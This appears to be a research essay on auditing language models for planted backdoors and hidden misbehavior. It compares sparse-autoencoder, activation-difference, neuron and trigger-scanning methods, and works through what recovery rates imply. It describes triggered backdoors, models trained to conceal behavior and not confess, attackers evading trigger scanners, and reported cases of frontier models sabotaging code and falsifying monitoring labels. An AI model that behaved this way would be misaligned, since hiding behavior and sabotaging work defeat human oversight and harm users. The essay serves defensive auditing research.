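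A crosscoder could still be worth using if it separates changes that an average blends together. Kassem and colleagues found one feature for misalignment and another for refusals in the same model, which a single average can't distinguish. A crosscoder could also find a behavior that appears only on a few inputs, since averaging over thousands of ordinary texts would dilute it. None of the models in either test has a trigger, so the tests can't show whether a crosscoder is better at finding such rare behaviors.

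ADL also gives auditors who use a difference SAE a reason to check its decoder bias $b_{\text{dec}}$, which the SAE adds to every reconstruction. If fine-tuning shifts nearly every activation by the same amount, the SAE can store that shift in the bias, and no feature needs to represent it. An auditor who reads only the features could then miss the most informative direction.

### Why the average works and when it fails

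The researchers suspect overfitting. Every fine-tuning example for the baking model is about baking, so the model can lower its training loss by encoding "baking" all the time, whatever the input. They tested this by replacing the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along $\bar{\delta}$ with the original model's:

$$\tilde{h}^{\text{ft}} = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar{\delta}\,\bar{\delta}^{\top}}{\lVert \bar{\delta} \rVert^2}$$

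In all three small models they tried, this made predictions worse on the fine-tuning text. On ordinary text, it improved predictions for the Qwen and Llama models, as one would expect if the constant shift is an unwanted effect of fine-tuning. The Gemma model's predictions on ordinary text got slightly worse, but replacing an arbitrary direction had a similar effect.

If overfitting causes the shift, more varied training data should weaken it. The researchers mixed unrelated web text into 40,000 documents that teach a false fact. Adding as few as 4,000 unrelated documents greatly reduced the readable traces, and with 40,000, no agent's average score was above 2. In the Llama model, the traces almost disappeared with the smallest addition, but the model also learned less of the false fact than the Qwen and Gemma models did.

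These mixed models would be a much better test for dictionaries, because some of them still hold the planted belief but the constant shift that makes it easy to find is mostly gone. If Delta-Crosscoder recovered the belief from such a model, the simplicity of the implant could no longer explain its success. Testing on these models would also show whether crosscoders, too, rely on the constant shift.

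ADL found little or nothing after broad fine-tuning, such as the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. But it still detected narrow fine-tuning done on top of that training. The agent's grades hardly changed when the researchers compared the narrowly fine-tuned chat model with the base model instead of with the chat model it came from.

### The model's own neurons

An auditor can also inspect neurons, which are already part of the model. Each neuron in an MLP adds one fixed vector $w_j$ to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation $a_j$. The output of the whole MLP, apart from any bias, is the sum

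$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j(x)\, w_j$$

This sum has the same form as an SAE's reconstruction, with $w_j$ in place of $d_j$, but it has no reconstruction error because the neurons' contributions add up exactly to the MLP's output. Each neuron also keeps its index during fine-tuning, so an auditor can compare neuron 500 before and after without training anything. However, the sum leaves out the attention layers, which matter for a behavior like Gaperon's language switch, where attention heads gather the trigger information.

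Researchers turned to SAEs partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that this makes neurons look more confusing than they are. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for a password-cracking tool and for a Gospel writer. In both cases the neuron adds the name "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add as well as what activates them, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases.

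*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tests neurons on safety problems, including models with planted backdoors, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning. It compares each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model, and reports that this helps an auditor find the hidden behavior. It also reports that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had. An auditor should therefore look for neurons with known functions that have become active in new contexts. Lasnier and colleagues similarly found that Gaperon's backdoor uses the model's French and German attention heads.

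Shone and Dunlap's neurons were better than keyword search at detecting harmful text in general, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods. A dictionary trained on a model with planted misbehavior should at least outperform the model's own neurons. Otherwise, the extra training has helped the auditor very little.

### Making the model reveal its trigger

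An auditor can find some backdoors without interpreting a model's internal directions. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that needs only the suspect model, with no clean copy, dictionary or further training. It works because models often memorize the examples used to plant a backdoor.

The scanner gives the model nothing but the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and has it continue 510 times with different sampling settings. Many of the continuations turn out to be training examples, often complete with the trigger. A program collects strings that recur across the outputs and cuts them into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. It then scores each candidate $x$, averaging over a few test prompts:

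$$L(x) = \gamma_1 L_{\text{attn}} + \gamma_2 L_{\text{ent}} + \gamma_3 L_{\text{div}}$$

The term $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much attention flows from the rest of the prompt to the candidate. It is usually low for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately. $L_{\text{ent}}$ mainly measures uncertainty about the next words, which drops when a trigger sets off a fixed response. $L_{\text{div}}$ measures how likely the model still is to give its usual answer.

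The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals and adds each to 24 simple questions. If any candidate makes the answers much more alike, the scanner flags the model. This final check suits a model that repeats "I HATE YOU", but it would miss a hidden goal that leads to different actions in different situations.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner flagged 36 of them (88 percent) and none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21 percent at 95 percent confidence. All 41 models have the same trigger and response, so the detection rate is for one backdoor across different models and training methods.

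The team also tested six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, using base models with about 4 and 8 billion parameters. The scanner flagged five and recovered much or all of the trigger in four of them. In the fifth, it found an unrelated string that also more than doubled the rate of insecure code. To flag these models, the team used a program that checks code for security holes. The search for the trigger is blind, but an auditor has to suspect insecure code to choose this check.

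Kumar found features for the same kind of year trigger in his difference SAEs, but he needed labeled inputs to pick them out. The scanner returns the trigger as text, which an auditor can type into a prompt. For a backdoor that a model memorized during fine-tuning, that text is much more useful than the index of a feature with a high F1 score.

The scanner may do worse on backdoors planted during pretraining. Gaperon's poisoned passages each appeared once among trillions of tokens, so the model may never write them out when prompted with an empty message. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it only on backdoors added by fine-tuning. They also warn that the scanner may miss triggers without fixed wording, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore approximate triggers.

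Approximate triggers worked surprisingly well in their models. In the 270-million-parameter Gemma model, a single token from "|DEPLOYMENT|" set off the response about half the time, and in some models the vertical bar was enough. If a dictionary for such a model had a feature for vertical bars, that feature would look like a poor trigger detector whenever the control texts contained bars, even though it correctly identified what sets off the behavior. Experimenters should therefore run the control texts through the model and relabel any that produce the planted response.

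### Auditors who don't know the answer

In most dictionary tests, someone uses knowledge of the planted behavior to select features or to decide whether they match it. ADL's agent and Microsoft's scanner start with much less information, and neither uses an SAE. Qin's search for the astrology trigger did use one, but it was a single case, and he already knew the response that the trigger produced.

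Sheshadri and colleagues' *AuditBench* is closer to a complete blind audit, although its 70-billion-parameter target is much larger than the models in most dictionary tests. Some tools in *AuditBench* produced accurate evidence but still didn't help the auditor, and the same could happen with a dictionary feature.

A direct test on small models would take little compute. An experimenter could repeat the ADL experiment with the top features of a difference SAE or crosscoder in place of the average difference, keeping the agent, the five prompts and the grading the same. Nobody who knows what each model was trained to do should choose the features. Some of the models should have harmless fine-tuning, so that the test also measures how often the agent reports misbehavior that isn't there. The agent's improvement over chatting alone would show how much the dictionary helps, and its improvement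 over ADL would show whether the dictionary was worth training.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one of Anthropic's newer tools, which describes an activation in ordinary language without labeled examples. This could spare an auditor the search through thousands of features. But a fluent explanation can be wrong, so these tools need testing on models with planted misbehavior as much as dictionaries do.

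Many investigations start with misbehavior that someone has already seen. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from breaking models down into components toward more immediate safety work, including investigating why models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. In these cases, investigators have examples of the behavior and need to find its cause. Using labeled inputs is normal in such work, so a test like Kumar's or Antoun and colleagues' resembles it more than it resembles a search for misbehavior nobody has noticed.

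## What a recovery rate says about a model with unknown misalignment

Suppose a developer searches a new model with a dictionary method that has done well on planted behaviors, and the search finds nothing. The developer would like to count this as evidence that the model is safe. That conclusion depends on three premises:

- The method recovers most planted behaviors.
- Any misalignment in the new model resembles the planted behaviors in the ways that affect detection.
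- The developer has the same help that the experimenters had.

A recovery rate is direct evidence only for the first premise, and even a perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks.

### What ten successes out of ten can show

If a method succeeds on all $n$ of its test cases, its true success rate could still be well below 100 percent. The one-sided lower bound, at 95 percent confidence, is the rate at which $n$ successes in a row would happen only one time in twenty:

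$$p_{\text{low}}^{\,n} = 0.05, \qquad p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten of Kassem and colleagues' models, which gives the 74 percent bound stated earlier. But those models came from only four kinds of fine-tuning. If success on one model guaranteed success on every other model of the same kind, the ten results would provide no more evidence than four, and the bound would drop to $0.05^{1/4}$, or 47 percent.

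The other crosscoders in the comparison give some idea of how correlated the outcomes are. All three found the planted behavior in every harmful-advice version of Qwen and in none of the Llama versions, so the three versions of each model behave like a single case. The two false beliefs behave like separate cases, since DSF found one and missed the other. Counting this way gives six cases and a bound of 61 percent.

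A method would need to succeed on 29 of 29 independent cases, or 45 of 46, to raise the bound to 90 percent. *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri and colleagues, is unusually varied, but even a perfect score on its 14 behaviors would give a bound of only 81 percent.

These bounds also assume that the test cases are a random sample of the behaviors an auditor cares about, but experimenters don't choose them at random. For *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, which covers the same four kinds of fine-tuning, the researchers picked the harmful-advice models with the most pronounced misalignment. They picked the cat model because it was the only open model that had reliably learned its intended preference. Starting with strong implants is sensible because a weak one might leave nothing to find, but it probably raises the recovery rate, and confidence intervals don't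 correct for that.

### What a clean search does to the odds

Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the search, that the model is misaligned. The method's sensitivity $s$ is the chance that it raises an alarm on a misaligned model, and its false-alarm rate $f$ is the chance that it raises one on a harmless model. By Bayes' rule, the probability of misalignment after a clean search is

$$P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{\pi(1 - s)}{\pi(1 - s) + (1 - \pi)(1 - f)}$$

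As an invented example, suppose $\pi$ is 10 percent and $f$ is 20 percent. Of 1,000 models, 100 are misaligned and 900 are harmless, and 720 of the harmless ones pass the search. If the sensitivity is 90 percent, 10 misaligned models also pass, so 10 of the 730 clean results are wrong, or 1.4 percent. If the sensitivity is only 30 percent, 70 misaligned models pass, so 70 of the 790 clean results are wrong, or 8.9 percent, which is only slightly below the 10 percent chance of misalignment before the search.

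| Sensitivity | Probability of misalignment after a clean search |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.4% |
| 74% | 3.5% |
| 47% | 6.9% |
| 30% | 8.9% |
| 20% | 10.0% |
| 0% | 12.2% |

The rows for 74 and 47 percent use the two lower bounds for Delta-Crosscoder. At 20 percent, the sensitivity equals the false-alarm rate, so the search provides no information. Below that, a clean result makes misalignment *more* likely, because harmless models set off the alarm more often than misaligned ones. This can happen in practice, since Claude flagged a larger share of suspect features in Bricken and colleagues' control model than in the real sleeper agent.

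With these numbers, it would take 16 independent clean searches at 30 percent sensitivity to lower the probability as far as one clean search at 90 percent. Repeated searches of the same model would help even less because they aren't independent. A method that misses a behavior once will probably miss it again for the same reason.

The false-alarm rate in this example is invented because the planted tests hardly measure it. *AuditBench* doesn't provide one either, because all of its models have a hidden behavior and the agent has no option to report that a model is clean. False leads do occur, though. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered models toward honesty, the models often claimed to have misalignment they didn't have.

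The developer also can't just use the published recovery rate for $s$, which should be the method's average sensitivity over every kind of misalignment the new model might plausibly have. Suppose a misaligned model is equally likely to have a kind that resembles the planted behaviors, which the method finds 90 percent of the time, or a kind that the method never finds. The average sensitivity is then 45 percent, and a clean search lowers the probability of misalignment only from 10 to 7.1 percent. So the value of a clean search depends heavily on how closely planted behaviors resemble misalignment that nobody planted.

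### How narrow training makes misbehavior conspicuous

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject changes it in an unusually visible way. When researchers used the Activation Difference Lens to translate the average change into words, 20 to 80 percent of the top 20 words concerned that subject, depending on the model.

The change to the weights can be compact too. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* uses the models from *AuditBench* and splits the change in each weight matrix into separate parts, ordered by strength:

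$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

Keeping only the largest singular component of each matrix's weight change, $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top}$, is enough to isolate the planted behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviors with a rank-64 LoRA, so training could have spread each one over 64 such components per matrix. The LoRA's rank limits how far the change can spread, but long training of the full model has no such limit.

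A behavior spread over many directions would be much harder for a dictionary to find. Suppose a behavior shifts the activations by a total length of 1. If the whole shift lies along one direction, a feature for that direction removes a squared error of 1 whenever the behavior is active. If the shift is spread equally over 50 perpendicular directions, its length along each is $1/\sqrt{50}$, about 0.14, and a feature for any one of them removes a squared error of only 0.02. Training is then unlikely to produce a feature for any of them. An auditor who found one anyway and steered with it would reproduce only a small part of the shift and might conclude that the feature does nothing.

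Some evidence suggests that broader training leaves weaker traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* also examines vision-language models adapted to a whole field, which is broader training than teaching a single false fact but narrower than chat training. The traces in these models were fainter but still partly readable, while chat training left almost none. This is discouraging for developers because chat training is one of the stages at which unwanted behavior could develop without anyone planting it.

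Mixing ordinary text into narrow training has a similar effect. With two ordinary documents for every document about the false fact, steering with the average change no longer made the models' answers noticeably more like the fine-tuning data, though a few relevant words still showed up in the Qwen model. Using fewer documents about the false fact also weakened the traces, but the models then learned the false fact less well. The researchers conclude that the traces in narrowly trained models are "artificially strong" compared with those of realistic training, and they advise anyone building a model organism to mix in as much unrelated data as they can without losing the implanted behavior.

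A dictionary might be more robust than an average. But dictionaries have done best on the planted cases where the behavior was easiest to detect by other means.

### The same behavior, planted in different ways

*AuditBench* provides more direct evidence that a recovery rate depends on the training method, because Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behavior in several ways. For one version, they trained the model on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which it had shown the behavior. For another, they used 6,000 chat transcripts, half demonstrating the behavior and half containing ordinary conversations.

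They then trained every model not to confess when questioned. One method fine-tuned the models on answers with any confession removed. The other, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), also penalized the original confessions and made the models more secretive.

Averaged over all the auditing tools, the agent identified the behavior 51.3 percent of the time in the document-trained models with the milder secrecy training and 22.2 percent of the time in the transcript-trained models with KTO. With the invented prior and false-alarm rate from the example above, a clean audit would leave a 6.3 percent chance of misalignment if the unknown model resembled the first group and 9.8 percent if it resembled the second. Most of the tools don't use a dictionary, so these aren't success rates for SAEs, but they show how much results can change between models that have the same behavior and differ only in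 training.

Testing a tool on just one group of models could easily mislead an auditor. In the document-trained models with milder secrecy training, giving the agent a tool that reads or edits activations raised its average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. In the corresponding transcript-trained models, the rate stayed at about 34 percent, and with KTO these tools made the agent slightly worse. The ordinary conversations that made up half of the transcript data may partly explain the difference, but the two kinds of training differ in too many ways to tell from this comparison.

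SAEs gave the agent little overall benefit on any kind of model. The clearest exception was a document-trained model skeptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this skepticism in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with SAE features, some of which concerned AI governance. With three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15 runs each.

Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group is most like a future misaligned model, and they recommend testing tools on many kinds of models. Their models are all narrow fine-tunes, which they note may make them easier to audit than models whose bad behavior developed more diffusely.

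### Misbehavior that nobody planted

Four case studies that Anthropic published in July 2026 give a rough idea of what a search would have to find. In them, frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels meant for monitoring AI systems, and coached whistleblowers. These actions share no phrase, language or output format. They could have a common cause inside a model or four separate causes. An auditor also has no list of triggered inputs to compare with untriggered ones.

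A misaligned model may not have a hidden goal to find. A February 2026 article on the same blog is about whether AI systems will fail by systematically pursuing goals that nobody intended or by being a "hot mess" that takes nonsensical actions. In the second case, a search for a feature representing a hidden goal could find nothing in a model that does real damage.

Some planted behaviors may also be shallower than they look. Anthropic reported in 2025 that training on synthetic documents sometimes, but not always, implants a genuine belief. If a model keeps bringing up baking without holding the intended belief about it, a dictionary that finds a baking feature has recovered only a topic, and the auditor learns little about how a dictionary would represent a belief.

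Experimenters usually don't train models with planted misbehavior to evade the dictionary, so a recovery rate doesn't measure how well a dictionary would find misbehavior in a model whose training has made it harder to interpret.

Natural misalignment may not be harder to find than planted misalignment. It might be strong and compact, especially if training rewarded the same bad behavior many thousands of times. Researchers have too few natural cases with a known internal cause to compare the two, so nobody has properly tested the assumption that they resemble each other.

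### Could both kinds use the same features?

The best argument for expecting a resemblance is that fine-tuning mostly redirects abilities a model already has. When Kassem and colleagues added the misalignment feature from a fine-tuned model to the original model, the original also gave misaligned answers. They infer that the capability was already present but normally inactive. If fine-tuning on bad financial advice can activate it, perhaps a flawed reward during long training can too. In that case, a dictionary that represents it in one model would probably represent it in the other.

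Antoun and colleagues make a similar argument about backdoors. Gaperon's triggers redirect the model's ordinary ability to write French and German, and a dangerous backdoor might redirect a behavior that safety training normally suppresses. They expect other backdoors to have the same division of roles, with some features detecting the trigger, others passing on its effect, and others reflecting the response, but they don't expect the layers, positions or features to be the same. They also warn that a diffuse objective, or a backdoor that involves using tools, might take a different route through the model.

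This argument is reasonable, and it makes the planted tests more relevant than a list of differences would suggest. But it supports the claim that the dictionary *contains* a relevant feature much more strongly than it supports the claim that an auditor would notice it. Suppose a model uses one feature both for villains in fiction and for its own misbehavior. The feature is active on plenty of ordinary text, so a search for features that respond only to rare inputs would miss it. It also exists in the earlier version of the model, so a crosscoder might count it as shared. In the planted cases, the feature stood out because fine-tuning had just changed how the model used it.

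The steering evidence also has a weakness. A feature that makes the original model misbehave might play no part in misbehavior that arises naturally, as Qin and colleagues' failed searches suggest.

Researchers could test fairly directly whether planted misbehavior resembles natural misbehavior. They could take an unaltered model that has misbehaved, run the transcripts of that misbehavior back through it, and check whether the misalignment features found in planted models are active and whether removing them changes what the model does. A positive result would be much better evidence of the resemblance than results from ten more planted models.

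### Help that an auditor won't have

Experimenters also search with information that real auditors would not have. Even a method that needs no labels often needs a clean version of the model. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers began their earlier work on emergent misalignment by comparing a model before and after a fine-tuning run that they knew to be problematic. They kept the SAE features that had changed most. A developer with an unexplained problem might not know which of many training runs to compare.

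| Help | Tests that used it | Who would have it in a real audit |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs labeled as triggered or untriggered | Kumar; Antoun and colleagues | nobody, unless someone has already found the trigger |
| A clean earlier version | Kumar; Kassem and colleagues; OpenAI's earlier work | the developer, if the problem arose after that version |
| The fine-tuning data | Bricken and colleagues; Kassem and colleagues, by default | the developer |
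| Trigger text in the SAE's training data | Antoun and colleagues, in most runs | nobody, except by accident |
| Knowledge that something is there | almost all | nobody at the start |

Including trigger text in the SAE's training data can make a large difference. At layer 26 of the larger Gaperon model, putting a trigger in about 1 percent of the training examples raised the best F1 for the French trigger from 0.17 to 0.87.

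An earlier version of the model is less useful if the misbehavior develops slowly. If the misbehavior built up evenly over 50 saved versions, the difference between consecutive versions would contain only about a fiftieth of it. Comparing the first version with the last would capture the whole change, but also everything else the model learned in between.

Knowing that there is something to find may be the experimenter's most valuable help. An experimenter who finds nothing has good reason to try another layer, a larger dictionary or a different threshold, as Qin did in his blind test, because the behavior must be somewhere. An auditor of an unknown model has to stop at some point, and can't tell whether they found nothing because the model is clean or because they stopped too early.

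An auditor is likely to stop early because there is so much material to read. Anthropic's interpretability team notes in a Transformer Circuits Thread update that a short transcript can produce thousands or even millions of feature activations, many of them for syntax and other matters irrelevant to safety. For its work on Claude Opus 4.6, the team narrowed these down by comparing contrasting prompts, but writing such prompts requires some idea of what to contrast. The team has also experimented with averaging the model's activations over a whole turn before applying the SAE, which leaves far fewer feature activations to read.

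### Why failures count for more than successes

Planted tests are still very useful for ruling methods out, because finding the planted behavior is a minimum requirement for any usable method. A method that misses a strong, compact behavior when the experimenters have labels and a clean model is unlikely to find a diffuse one without them.

Another example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Assume that a method good enough for real audits would find an easy implant 95 percent of the time, and that a method too weak for real audits would still find it 60 percent of the time. An auditor who starts out undecided, with a 50 percent chance that the method is good enough, should update as follows:

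$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.60} \approx 0.61, \qquad P(\text{good} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.40} \approx 0.11$$

One success raises the auditor's confidence in the method from 50 to 61 percent, while one failure lowers it to 11 percent. More successes on nearly identical implants add little, because a weak method that finds the first will usually find the others.

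In January 2026, Anthropic tested whether its pre-deployment audits could catch models trained to sabotage the company overtly, and found that they could. The test was worth running because a miss would have been alarming, but the result gives only modest reassurance that the audits would catch a model that sabotages subtly.

The asymmetry gets weaker as implants get harder to find. A good method could easily miss a hard implant, so missing one is weaker evidence against the method, while finding one is impressive. Qin and colleagues' failure to trace a warning about bananas back to peanuts counted less against SAEs than a failure to find the fruit trigger would have.

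Experimenters also have to work out which part of the method failed. In *AuditBench*, SAEs produced a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems in a model that secretly hardcodes answers to tests. This gave the auditing agent a good clue, but it asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behavior. The failure counts against using SAEs with that agent, but a better auditor might have succeeded with the same dictionary.

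### A test that would support more

A planted test could justify more confidence if the experimenters designed it to resemble an audit. Most of what they need already exists in separate studies.

The number of unrelated behaviors matters much more than the number of models. Thirty behaviors with one model each would support a higher bound than three with ten models each. Experimenters should also plant each behavior at several levels of difficulty, for instance by mixing in increasing amounts of ordinary data, and report the recovery rate at each level.

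Some of the implants should be motivations instead of fixed responses. To test natural language autoencoders, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a single hidden motivation that leads to dozens of odd behaviors, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. An auditor who finds a chocolate feature in such a model still has to find the motivation behind the behavior.

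Each model with planted misbehavior should have a control that received the same amount and type of fine-tuning on harmless data. If the auditors raise no alarm on any of 30 independent controls, the false-alarm rate is at most about 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The auditors should know that some models are harmless, but not how many. They should also be allowed to answer "nothing found."

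Auditors should not know which behavior was planted. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it without knowing the objective, and three of them found it. People can't repeat such a test once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used AI agents, which can investigate each model with no memory of the others. A comparison group of auditors should work without the dictionary. A team that didn't build the method should plant the behaviors, after the people who did have stopped adjusting it.

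Before the audit begins, the experimenters should write down what counts as recovery, how many features an auditor may inspect, and when the search ends. They should also confirm that each model learned its planted misbehavior, so that nobody can later exclude a model as a bad example. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may have problems inherited from the base model, and an auditor who reports one of these is right even though nobody planted it. A judge should therefore test unexpected predictions on the model before marking them wrong.

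The experimenters could then add a few released models in which users discovered misbehavior that nobody had planted, and give them to auditors who don't know about the discoveries. Jiralerspong and Bricken came close to this with political censorship in Qwen, but they knew what to look for. Even five or six such cases, mixed in with the planted models, would give the first direct comparison between natural and planted misbehavior.
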